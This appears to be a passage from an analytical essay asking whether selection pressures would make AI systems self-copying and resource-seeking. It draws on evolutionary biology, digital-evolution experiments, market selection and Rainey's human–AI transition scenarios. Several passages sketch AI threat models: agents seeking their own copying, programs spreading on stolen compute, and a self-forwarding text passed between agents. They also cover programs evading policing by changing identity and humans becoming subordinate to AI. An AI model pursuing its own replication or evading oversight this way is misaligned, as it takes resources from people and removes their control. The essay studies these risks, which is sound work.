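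Their positive theorem assumes weak selection, meaning that interactions have only a small effect on survival or reproduction, and that migration rates don't evolve. Under these conditions a single kind of goal matches the uninvadable strategies in every game. With two adults on a patch, an individual that plays x against a neighbour that plays y behaves as if it were maximising

(1 − λ)(1 − r) π(x, y) + (1 − λ) r π(x, x) + λ(1 − r) [π(x, y) − π(y, x)]

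Here π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, r is the relatedness of neighbours, and λ measures how strongly they compete for places on the patch. The three terms stand for the individual's own payoff, the payoff it would get if its neighbour acted as it does, and the amount by which its payoff exceeds its neighbour's.

Both r and λ depend on how far offspring travel. If one adult per patch dies at a time, and a share m of offspring migrate, r is (1 − m)/(1 + m) and λ is (1 − m)²/[2 − (1 − m)²]. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are:

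| Offspring that migrate | Own payoff | Payoff if both act alike | Lead over neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 13% | 59% | 28% |

If all offspring migrate, neighbours are unrelated and their young don't compete on the same patch, so only the individual's own payoff counts. If most stay, a neighbour is probably a relative that inherited the same behaviour, so the payoff when both act alike matters more. But the neighbour's young also compete for the same few places, which makes it worthwhile to get a higher payoff than the neighbour. The game and its payoffs can be identical in all three rows, so anyone who claims that selection produces individuals that look after themselves has to specify who lives near whom and who competes with whom.

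The theorem does not describe what goes on inside the individual. Lehmann and colleagues note that different goal functions can produce the same behaviour, and their result applies equally to organisms that represent no goals. They treat the evolution of goals as a separate question. They suggest that in a changeable environment, selection may act directly on the goals of cognitively sophisticated organisms, which then choose their own actions.

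### Why hunger is more common than a desire for descendants

People mostly want things like food, status and sex, even though selection, if it can act on goals, would seem to favour wanting as many descendants as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, discusses this in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, whose title comes from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation-executer does what worked for its ancestors, whether or not it still works. Sugar and fat were scarce and valuable to early humans, and those who liked them left more descendants. People still like them now that sweets are cheap and plentiful. Someone whose goal was to spread their genes would stop eating sweets once they did more harm than good.

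In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels treat the design of an individual's utility function, which describes what it wants and how much, as a problem about information. If an individual perfectly understood how its actions affect reproduction, it would only need to want offspring, and would work out for itself when to eat. Real individuals understand this poorly. Selection has in effect tested diets over thousands of generations, while one animal sees only a few results, many of them too late to be useful. An inherited liking for certain foods makes up for what the individual doesn't know.

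The same reasoning explains why animals have desires as well as reflexes. An animal knows things about its surroundings that its genes can't contain, such as whether there is a lion beside the fruit. If there is, fear of the lion can override the desire for fruit, whereas a rule to eat all ripe fruit would be fatal.

A direct goal of leaving copies would win if an individual could work out what promotes copying better than its inherited drives do. Suppose that a correct choice is worth b extra copies. Inherited drives lead to the correct choice in a fraction p of cases, and reasoning directly about copying does so in a fraction q, at a cost of c copies for the time and energy it takes. The direct goal has higher fitness if

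(q − p)b > c

Suppose a correct choice yields one more copy than a wrong one. If drives are right 90% of the time and reasoning only 70%, drives yield more copies even if reasoning uses no resources. If the environment then changes so that drives are right only half the time, while reasoning is still right 70% of the time, reasoning yields 0.2 more copies per choice, or 0.15 more if it uses resources worth 0.05 copies.

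This comparison overstates the advantage of the direct goal, because an intelligent animal can also reason about how to satisfy its drives. A hungry person can plan a hunt or plant a field without thinking about descendants. The direct goal has an advantage only when following the drives would lead to less copying and the individual can tell. Selection can favor the direct goal only if such situations last long enough and some individuals already have the goal.

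An AI system could therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't want to be copied. A strong drive to gather resources could be enough. Selection can spread such a drive, as it spread hunger, if systems that gather more resources also tend to be copied more.

### Did selection succeed with humans?

People who use human evolution to predict how AI training will turn out disagree about what happened to humans. Selection favoured genes that left more copies, but Yudkowsky and others think it failed to give humans the goal of leaving more copies. Once people had contraception, they used it to have fewer children. By United Nations estimates, women worldwide had about five children each on average in the early 1950s and now have a little over two, while women in South Korea now have fewer than one. Very few men try to donate sperm as often as they can, though this would let them have many children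 with little effort.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) argues the opposite, that selection largely succeeded. He measures success by the number of humans, which has grown from perhaps a few million before farming to more than eight billion. Others who share this view point to parental care. Most parents put great effort into raising their children, and many people who can't conceive go through expensive and painful treatment to have a child.

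Population size is weak evidence about goals. Bacteria far outnumber people without representing any goal, and much of the growth in human population came from better food and medicine. Selection also concerns differences within a population rather than its size. As Lehmann and Rousset note, average fitness in a population of constant size is always one, however strong selection is. Fertility rates are also weak evidence, because they measure how many children people have, not why. In principle, someone who wanted as many descendants as possible might have only a few children, to give each a better chance. But this does not easily explain why fertility in rich countries is below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, since nearly all children there survive to adulthood.

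Contraception itself is better evidence, because it works rather like Dickinson's lever test. It removes one result of sex, pregnancy, and people still have sex, so reproduction isn't their only reason for having it. Adoption is a similar test for parental care. Adoptive parents, unlike the warbler, know that the children they care for carry none of their genes. Fertility treatment shows that having a child is still a represented goal for many people. But most of them stop at two or three children, even though each further child who survives and reproduces would increase their fitness.

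Selection did give many people a desire for children, which is close to its target but mattered less to fitness before reliable contraception. Couples who wanted sex usually had children whether or not they wanted them, so a separate desire for children added less to fitness than it does now. The contraceptive pill has been on sale only since 1960, or for two or three generations. If the desire for children is partly heritable, and the people who feel it most strongly have the largest families, selection will now make it more common.

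## When selection favours agents over simple copiers

Premise 3 is that a system gets copied especially well if it pursues survival, copying and resources as goals. Viruses are evidence against this, because they are the most numerous replicators on Earth, at an estimated 10³¹ particles, and they don't plan. Animals that plan evolved late and make up a tiny share of living things. Premise 3 is therefore true only under some conditions, if it is true at all, and experiments with very simple replicators help to identify them.

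### Viral RNA in a test tube

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, selected RNA only for fast copying. They put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with chemical building blocks and replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. After 20 minutes they moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture to a fresh tube with new enzyme and building blocks. Molecules that multiplied faster made up more of the sample, so more of them reached the next tube. Over the 75 reactions, the researchers shortened the reaction time in stages, first to 15 minutes and finally to 5, to keep favouring faster copying.

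RNA made after the fourth transfer could not infect bacteria. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83% of its length, and new molecules appeared 15 times as fast as with the original RNA. The shorter length accounts for a factor of about 5.9, because each molecule needs only 17% of the material. The enzyme's rate of synthesis was also 2.6 times as high, which accounts for the rest (5.9 × 2.6 ≈ 15). Random fragments of the viral RNA can't complete the copying process, so selection kept the parts that the enzyme needs. It also seems to have improved how well those parts work with the enzyme.

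In a bacterium, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the replicase, but in the tube it needed no coat and the experimenters supplied the replicase. A replicator tends to lose the ability to make whatever its surroundings supply, if keeping that ability slows copying. But the tube was an unusually simple environment, where every molecule met the same conditions and nothing unexpected happened, so the result doesn't mean that selection always simplifies replicators.

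### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described giving replicators a slightly richer environment, a simulated computer called Tierra. He wrote an 80-instruction program that measured its own length, copied itself into free memory and set the copy running. He put one of these programs in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The system gave each program slices of processor time and introduced random errors. Once memory was about 80% full, with some 375 programs, the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray offered no reward for doing anything other than copying.

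Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a Tierra run. A change to a single bit could produce one by making a marker in the middle of a program look like its end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, leaving out the code for copying. But programs could run each other's code, though they couldn't overwrite it, so the short copy could reproduce by using the copying code of a complete program, its host, if one was close enough in memory. Parasites multiplied faster than their hosts until hosts became scarce. Then most parasites had no copying code within reach and died out, and the hosts recovered.

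More elaborate programs then evolved. Some 79-instruction hosts were resistant to the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite got past their resistance. When a parasite ran the code of a "hyper-parasite", that code took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. After the hyper-parasites had wiped out the parasites, programs evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar programs. Cheaters as short as 27 instructions then exploited this cooperation.

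Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study the prospect of evolving AI, conclude from decades of experiments like these that selfish replication without human control reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra is good evidence for parasitism and cheating, which arose there in programs that represented no goals. So uncontrolled copying of software could do a lot of harm even if premise 3 is false.

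Whether Tierra favoured short programs depended on how it allocated processor time. Ray could make each program's share proportional to its length raised to a power he chose. Suppose copying time is proportional to length. If the power is 0, every program gets the same share, so a 40-instruction program copies itself twice as fast as an 80-instruction one. If the power is 1, they copy equally fast, and if it is 2, the longer program copies itself twice as fast.

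In Ray's longest runs, where the power was 1, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. In a run that favoured large programs, some grew beyond 23,000 instructions. These runs show that selection for small size came from how Ray allotted processor time, and that he could reverse it, though a longer program isn't necessarily more capable.

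### Complex functions in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system of digital organisms, to study how complex abilities evolve. They started each run with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself and do nothing else. Each run lasted long enough for nearly 16,000 generations of the original program.

An organism ran faster if it performed logical operations on numbers that the system supplied. Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine operations. The two easiest each doubled an organism's processor time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they match. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine got 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

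| Operations rewarded | Runs | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU never evolved when none of the simpler operations was rewarded, though no particular one of them was necessary. In the 23 runs where EQU evolved with all nine rewards, the parent of the first organism to perform it could already perform at least four simpler operations, and typically seven. In the run that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, most of which had evolved earlier. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half, but EQU would not have worked without it.

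The runs that rewarded only EQU failed despite producing more variants. They produced 21.5 million different programs on average, against 12.2 million in the runs that rewarded everything, because their organisms tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. Like Spiegelman's RNA, these organisms gained nothing from extra length. In the successful runs, 20 of the 23 mutations that completed EQU would have reduced fitness if EQU had not been rewarded, since most of them broke some other operation or slowed copying.

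This matters for premise 3, which assumes that resource-seeking agents appear among the variants. An organism that performs EQU is not an agent, and planning ahead is presumably much harder than comparing two strings. If planning has to evolve from scratch, the steps towards it must also bring a reproductive advantage. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, warn that the later benefits of a mental ability can't explain how it arose, because "evolution is not prospective".

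The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a ladder of abilities. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection, Skinnerian creatures also learn from the results of their actions, and Popperian creatures also have an internal model in which they can test an action before taking it. Selection can't favour the steps towards a Popperian creature for benefits that only its descendants will enjoy. Barron and colleagues suggest that changes in the structure of nervous systems spread for ordinary reasons, such as efficiency, and later made new abilities possible. The first nerve networks, for example, probably helped many-celled animals coordinate their bodies. Much later, insect brains had feedback loops that support simple predictions of an action's results. Agency could therefore have begun as a by-product, as long as each step was useful when it appeared.

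### The break-even rule

A simple rule gives the condition under which flexible behaviour pays. Let p be the probability that an individual meets a novel situation, one that its inherited routine handles badly. Let b be the number of extra copies that flexible behaviour gains in that situation, and c the number of copies that its machinery costs. An individual pays c whether or not the situation arises, so flexible behaviour spreads only if

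pb > c

Suppose that flexible behaviour adds half a copy when an individual meets a novel situation (b = 0.5) but always takes away a twentieth of a copy (c = 0.05). It then breaks even when 10% of individuals meet a novel situation (p = 0.1). If only 4% do, flexible individuals gain 0.02 copies on average and lose 0.05, so they die out. If 30% do, they gain 0.15 and lose 0.05, a net gain of 0.10. When inflexible individuals leave two copies each, flexible ones then leave 2.1, and the ratio of flexible to inflexible individuals grows by 5% per generation. Starting from one in a thousand, flexible individuals would make up half the population after about 140 generations.

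In Spiegelman's tube p was practically zero, so even machinery that needed very few resources to handle surprises would have been a waste. The experimenters using Avida made the benefit of complex behaviour huge.

The rule also leaves out an alternative to flexible individuals. A lineage can cope with novelty by producing many slightly different copies, most of which fail. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics this way, and Spiegelman's RNA became resistant to a chemical that slowed its copying. When copies are numerous and take few resources to make, this reduces b, because an inflexible lineage is likely to include a few individuals that can already handle the new situation.

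### Learning needs the right kind of change

The best-known account of why minds evolved is the environmental complexity thesis, which Godfrey-Smith set out in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. It holds that the function of cognition is to enable an organism to deal with a complex environment. Grove uses the thesis to explain why humans are an exception to the standard prediction that variable environments favour organisms that reproduce quickly. As the environment of human ancestors became more variable, their brains tripled in size, their body weight roughly doubled, and their reproduction must have slowed. Grove's explanation is that cognition helped them cope with this variability, as fast reproduction helps other species.

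According to a review in Times Higher Education, the book's thesis does not depend on any theory of how the mental machinery works, so it gives only limited support to premise 3. A complex environment may favour flexible behaviour, but habits and simple rules can also be flexible, and the premise requires agents that represent their goals.

A more variable environment doesn't always favour learning, either. The biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that the value of learning depends on the timing of change. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning is useful when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one.

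For example, suppose that an animal visits one of two feeding sites 20 times in its life, and only one of the sites has food at any time. An animal with an inherited rule always goes to the same site. A learner chooses at random for its first four visits, and then keeps going to the site where it has found food. Their average numbers of meals are:

| Where the food is | Inherited rule | Learner |
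|---|---|---|
| At the same site in every generation | 20 | 18 |
| At a random site in each generation, but fixed for life | 10 | 18 |
| At a random site on every visit | 10 | 10 |

The inherited rule gets 20 meals in the first case because selection has had time to fit it to the site. If the machinery for learning uses as much energy as three meals provide, the learner does better only in the second case, by 15 meals to 10. It ends up five meals behind in the first case and three behind in the third.

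More detailed models support this. Eliassen and colleagues (2009) compared foragers that learn with foragers that follow fixed rules, and found that learning is most efficient when experience is a reliable guide and conditions change little over time. According to *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (2023), very fast change also selects against learning by copying others, because individuals pick up outdated information.

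Good foresight can be a disadvantage. In *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* (2011), simulated agents that predicted the results of their actions most accurately sometimes lost to less accurate rivals. The accurate predictors adapted so closely to current conditions that they did badly when conditions changed, while their rivals stayed closer to what worked on average.

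### What learning costs a fruit fly

The cost c is hard to measure, but experiments on fruit flies show that it exists. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies for 51 generations under conditions meant to favour learning. The flies could lay their eggs on jelly of two fruit flavours, one of which had earlier contained a bitter substance. Mery and Kawecki bred only from eggs laid on the other flavour, and they switched which flavour was bitter from one generation to the next. As in the second row of the feeding example, no fixed preference worked for long, and the flies evolved to learn better.

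In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki report that larvae from the populations that had evolved better learning were worse competitors than larvae from control populations, even when they had no occasion to use that ability. The break-even rule assumes such a disadvantage.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found a trade-off between learning and lifespan. Flies from populations with better learning died sooner, and flies from long-lived populations scored almost 40% lower on a learning test when young, though not when old. None of this gives c as a number of copies, which would depend on how crowded the larvae are and how long flies survive in the wild. But it does show that better learning has drawbacks, so selection may leave an animal less clever than it could be.

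### Agents that people have already built

An animal has to grow a new brain in every generation, but anyone with the storage can copy a trained model in minutes. For software, c comes mostly from inference, which means running the model to produce answers or actions. A program that calls a large model for every decision uses far more computation than one that follows a short list of fixed instructions.

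Agents also don't have to evolve from simpler programs. Avida's organisms had to assemble EQU one mutation at a time, but developers have already built AI agents that plan and use tools, and can copy them whole. The failure of all 50 runs that rewarded only EQU is therefore weak evidence about whether agents will appear among AI systems. Selection can act on the differences between the agents that already exist.

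This changes what the break-even rule compares. If two agents run the same model with the same resources, and one also tries to get itself copied, the burden of the planning machinery is the same for both and cancels out. The only difference is the effect of the added goal, which may require a few more actions now and then. If those actions reduce the agent's expected copies by 0.001 instead of 0.05, and the goal still gains half a copy when there is an opportunity, selection favours the goal once such opportunities arise for more than one agent in 500, rather than one in 10. The goal could therefore spread among agents that already plan, even if its benefit would never have been enough for planning to evolve.

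But if owners delete agents that try to spread, the gain b is negative and no value of p makes the goal worthwhile. Many AI systems are also in the same position as Spiegelman's RNA, because people supply the copying. A company that runs a popular model makes as many copies as its customers need, whether or not the model tries to spread, so trying produces no extra copies. If the attempts also take computation away from customers' work, selection will tend to remove them, much as it removed the genes for the virus's coat.

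Customers also pay for inference, so their demand acts rather like the rewards in Avida. As long as they want systems that can handle unfamiliar tasks, flexible systems will spread despite their cost. This favours useful agents, whose goals needn't include their own survival.

### Would small programs win an open contest?

Outside such markets, nobody pays for an agent's computation, and small programs that use little of it would arguably outcompete agents. Suppose programs compete for stolen computer time. A simple script uses one unit of computation each time it tries to copy itself to another machine. An agent that studies each machine first uses 1,000 units per attempt but succeeds half the time. With a million units, the agent makes 1,000 attempts and leaves 500 copies. The script makes a million attempts, so it leaves more copies than the agent if more than one attempt in 2,000 succeeds.

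Some real programs have spread well by simple copying. In January 2003 a 376-byte worm called SQL Slammer infected some 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It sent copies of itself to random addresses and got in through a flaw in a database program. An agent that paused to study its targets would have spread far more slowly.

But Slammer could exploit only that one flaw, so its success rate fell towards zero once administrators blocked its traffic and repaired their software. Against defences that keep changing, an agent that can find new flaws may do better even if it uses 1,000 times the resources. The break-even rule applies again, with p as the chance that a known method has stopped working. If defenders take months to repair a flaw, however, scripts have time to spread, and people can write new ones for new flaws without running an agent on every machine.

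Agents could also help small replicators spread. Tierra's parasites succeeded because they could use the copying code in longer programs nearby. Similarly, a short text that leads AI agents to forward it to other agents would need almost no storage, and the agents that read it would supply all the computation and planning needed to spread it. If agents became common, texts like this might outnumber them.

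Because the agent uses more computation, scripts can also predominate by number of copies while agents predominate by share of resources. Suppose each running copy of the agent uses 1,000 times as much computation as each running copy of the script. If 99 of every 100 running programs are scripts and one is the agent, the agent uses about 91% of the computation.

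## Resource capture and selfishness: what competition rewards and what restrains it

A lineage can gain a growing share of a resource just by putting more of what it earns back into growth. Suppose two lineages of programs earn money from customers and use it to rent more computers, and each could grow by 10% a month if it reinvested everything. One does, but the other spends a tenth of its earnings on something else, such as free services for people who can't pay, so it grows by only 9%.

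The faster lineage starts with 1% of the computers. The ratio of its computers to the other lineage's is then 1 to 99, and it rises each month by a factor of 1.10/1.09, or about 1.0092. The number of months until the two are level is

t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09) ≈ 503

So the faster lineage has half of the computers after about 42 years and 99% after another 42, even if neither lineage wants anything.

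The example assumes constant growth rates, which nothing could keep up for so long. At 9% a month, the slower lineage would become nearly seven billion billion times as large in 503 months. The shares change in the same way, though, if the number of computers is fixed and both lineages lose the same proportion of theirs each month. The slower lineage gains computers while there is room to grow, even as its share falls, but loses them once the total is fixed.

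The example also assumes that the slower lineage gains nothing from its spending. If it spends the money on security, and attacks regularly destroy half of the unprotected lineage's computers, the slower lineage wins in the long run as long as the attacks come more often than about once every 76 months.

The advantage also depends on faithful inheritance, as in the earlier example of leaky copying. It disappears if one in 110 of the faster lineage's computers switches each month to a version that spends like the rival lineage, or if a regulator confiscates the same fraction each month. A regulator can therefore cancel a small growth advantage with little effort, but must keep doing so wherever the faster lineage operates.

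### The burning frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) applied this kind of reasoning to the settlement of space. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled stars, so whoever arrives first keeps them. Colonists differ in their values, colonies act independently, and the process lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

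Suppose a frontier colony launches N seeds and on average one in A survives the journey, leaving N/A daughter colonies. If N/A is more than one, some colonists can give up some of this surplus to spread faster, by launching sooner or flying farther. Their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until N/A equals one. A colony at a stable frontier may therefore turn its resources into a million seeds, of which only one survives.

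Colonists in this position will devote a great deal of resources to making tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is constant along the journey and one plain seed in a trillion survives, doubling the seeds' resistance raises the survival rate to one in a million. Hanson calculates that each tougher seed is therefore worth a million plain ones.

He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind inherit the values of the frontier, so they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. They ignore resources that can't support rapid growth, such as most of a star's light. In this model, selection favours seizing only the resources that colonists can use quickly.

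Hanson's model depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that his colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances. Colonists who travel very long distances at a time would go through few, and might behave differently.

Selection also favors pure expansionists only slightly if colonists can postpone acting on what they care about. Settlers who want to create happy societies can expand at full speed first and build those societies once there is nowhere left to reach. The instruction to do so would take up very little of a seed's memory. If it slowed their growth by one part in a trillion, purely expansionist rivals that started with 1% of the total would need about 4.6 trillion generations to reach half, and the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach long before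 that. This strategy works only if settlers keep their original goal for billions of years and can defend what they have settled.

Hanson left coordination among colonies to later work. In an essay on the same subject, he says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes coordination central in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which is about competition among future minds, including computer emulations of people. He contrasts minds that spend time on things like humour, love and art with minds that only do what helps them multiply. In one scenario, workers with no interest in leisure displace the rest. In another, minds replace more and more of their mental functions with cheaper specialised modules, until the economy is highly productive and nobody in it is conscious.

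Bostrom concludes that under certain conditions the only remedy is a global policy that changes which traits are advantageous, for example by taxing those who do nothing but multiply. He argues that the policy must be global because any smaller group that restrains itself loses ground to outsiders. This would require what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government.

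However, if defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a community that spends a tenth of its income on art can keep what it has even as its share of the total falls. Bostrom's claim that a singleton is the only safeguard is most convincing where the growing lineages can take what others already own, or where everyone needs the same scarce resource. Even then, the singleton has to last, because growth-directed lineages would start to gain again if it collapsed.

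### Which investors survive

Economists have long made a similar argument about firms, called the market selection hypothesis. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), argued that competition keeps the firms that make profits, whether through foresight or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while all the remaining travellers are on that road, and an observer might think them wise. Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), used selection to defend the common assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that firms that fall far short of maximum profit tend to lose resources, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised it. Profit maximisation is then an as-if goal, in the sense used in earlier sections.

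Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined the idea mathematically in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). They found that selection among investors doesn't simply favour the most rational, even if rational means having correct beliefs and choosing consistently in light of them. A simple bet shows why. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and investors who bet on heads either double their stake or lose it. Each of three investors bets a fixed share of its wealth on every toss:

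| Investor | Believed chance of heads | Share of wealth staked | Long-run growth per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and moderate | 60% | 20% | +2.0% |
| Well informed and bold | 60% | 50% | −3.3% |
| Mistaken and moderate | 55% | 10% | +1.5% |

The bold investor knows the odds and raises its *expected* wealth by 10% with every toss. But a win followed by a loss leaves it with 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of what it had, and a typical run of tosses ruins it. The mistaken investor does much better because its stake happens to be closer to the size that maximises long-run growth.

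In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley studied markets in which people can insure against every possible event. Long-run survival in these markets depends on how accurate investors' beliefs are and how patient they are, not on their attitudes to risk. Among investors with equally accurate beliefs, the most patient end up with almost everything, because the others consume more of their wealth. This is the same effect as in the example of the two lineages. Without such complete insurance, these results can fail, and investors with accurate beliefs may not survive.

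Unlike a single investor, a lineage with thousands of copies can spread its risk. If each copy bets on a separate coin and the copies pool their winnings, their good and bad luck cancels out. Staking half then yields close to 10% per toss and staking a fifth only 4%, so the lineage that stakes more grows faster. Hanson uses this reasoning to argue that colonists will treat single seeds as expendable, though he makes an exception for disasters that strike a whole region at once. Copies of the same program may share a security flaw, and a lineage whose copies can all fail together faces the same risk as a single investor who stakes too much.

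### Kin, partners and police

Biologists call an act selfish if it raises the actor's fitness at the expense of others, whatever its motive, and Hendrycks expects selection to make AI systems selfish in this sense. But selection favours helping under some conditions, which is why animals also share food, warn each other of danger and raise one another's young.

The best-known condition is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Helping costs the helper c offspring and brings the recipient b more. Relatedness, r, measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the gene variant that causes the helping. The variant spreads if

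rb > c

An act might leave the actor with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more, so the benefit b is 3. Helping spreads between full siblings, whose relatedness r is 1/2, because rb is 1.5 and exceeds the actor's loss of 1, but not between half-siblings, whose r is 1/4 and rb only 0.75. The calculation is reliable only if the effects of different individuals' acts are additive.

If programs could help each other in this way, identical copies in a varied population would have a relatedness (r) of 1, and a program that gave up one copy of itself to allow two others would spread. But r measures how closely the helper is related to the recipient relative to the recipient's competitors. If every program in a market is the same, helping another copy doesn't increase the variant's share, because the programs that lose out are also copies. Hamilton's rule also doesn't protect outsiders,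 since a thousand copies that help each other may be far better at taking resources from everyone else than a thousand copies that compete with each other.

Unrelated individuals can restrain each other if they meet repeatedly. Robert Axelrod and Hamilton analysed this case in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Suppose two partners each decide in every round whether to help, at cost c to the helper and benefit b to the other, and that there is a probability w of another round. A "tit for tat" player helps first and then copies its partner's last move. Two such players each gain b − c per round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player that never helps gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better policy against tit for tat if

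w > c/b

If helping gives the partner 3 units and takes 1 from the helper, this restraint requires more than a one-in-three chance that the two will meet again. It disappears if a player can change its identity after cheating, or if one player becomes so strong that its partner can no longer withhold anything the stronger player needs. A program that can delete its records and reappear under another name would meet the first of these conditions.

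Policing can work where neither kinship nor repeated dealings are enough. Worker honeybees, for example, eat each other's eggs. A queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, but to a half-sister's sons it is only 1/8, so she does better by removing the half-sister's eggs and raising the queen's. Her relatedness to her own sons would be 1/2, so she also has a reason to lay eggs herself. Selfish individuals can therefore police each other, as long as they can detect cheating and stop it at little loss to themselves.

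### When groups become individuals

Selection has sometimes gone further and turned groups of competitors into individuals, in events biologists call major evolutionary transitions. Genes joined to form chromosomes, one ancient microbe came to live inside another and formed the complex cell, and single cells gave rise to many-celled bodies. The parts lost most of their ability to reproduce on their own, so they could generally leave descendants only by helping the whole reproduce. Competition among the parts is not fully suppressed, however. Cancer cells descend from cells that escaped the controls on division, and selection within the body favours them until the body dies.

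Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment in which selection on groups held back the faster-growing members. His colleagues put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria in each of 60 wells. The green bacteria grew faster than the red. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded 30 wells and started two new wells from each of the other 30, using a sample of about 100 cells for each new well. When they chose the surviving wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, the color of an equal mixture, red and green continued to coexist.

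The bacteria had not evolved any way of cooperating that could explain this. The researchers imposed the restraint by destroying half of the communities every two days. Rainey predicts that continuing this would favour bacteria whose interactions keep the mixture even, and the communities might then no longer need outside selection. He also describes how similar selection could happen in nature. Bacterial mats grow around separate reeds in a pond, some mats collapse, and cells from longer-lived mats colonise the empty reeds. Cells that grow more slowly but hold their mat together can then do better in the long run.

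Rainey proposes that people and AI could go through such a transition if, for example, a law required every person to have an AI device and parents to copy what is on theirs to their children's. A person and a device would then form a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its features. A device that helped its owner raise children would be copied more often, while one that harmed them would tend to disappear. Rainey expects that over many generations the two would become increasingly dependent on each other and their reproductive interests would align.

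His own experiment suggests a difficulty. Selection on communities of bacteria worked because it acted every 48 hours, before green could take over in most wells. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, and in that time people could copy and modify software thousands of times. If software also spread directly from one device to another, the programs best at spreading would take over long before differences in family size had any effect. The law would have to prevent this direct spread, much as bodies normally keep mitochondria, the structures that power cells, from moving between people.

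*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) considers other routes. Independently replicating AI lineages could form partnerships with people, though these would need policing or a choice of partners to contain conflict. Businesses could also replicate if AI systems stored their routines and knowledge, because people could copy those systems to start similar companies. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produce the most successful copies, and these combinations would probably keep employees who comply with the AI's decisions.

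One partner can become subordinate to another even when their interests merge. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. This scenario is far from present practice. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of related work by Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg, calls the idea "still speculative".

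### When parasites spare their hosts

Selection favours the parasites that infect the most new hosts, and harm to the present host counts against a parasite only to the extent that it reduces this number. People sometimes say that parasites evolve to become harmless because a parasite that kills its host destroys its home, but this is not a general law. We therefore can't use it to conclude that AI systems that depended on people would have little tendency to harm them.

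Consider three strains of a disease. A more harmful strain produces more virus, so it infects more people per day, but it also kills sooner:

| Strain | New infections per day | Average days infectious | New infections per host | Early growth rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.08 |
| Intermediate | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 0.35 |
| Severe | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 |

Once the disease has settled at a steady level, the intermediate strain wins because each host passes it to the most others. The mild strain spreads less than it could. At the start of an epidemic, when almost everyone is uninfected, the severe strain grows fastest (each infected host causes 0.8 new infections per day, and one infected host in five is lost daily). As on Hanson's frontier, killing the host quickly is no disadvantage as long as there are always new ones to infect.

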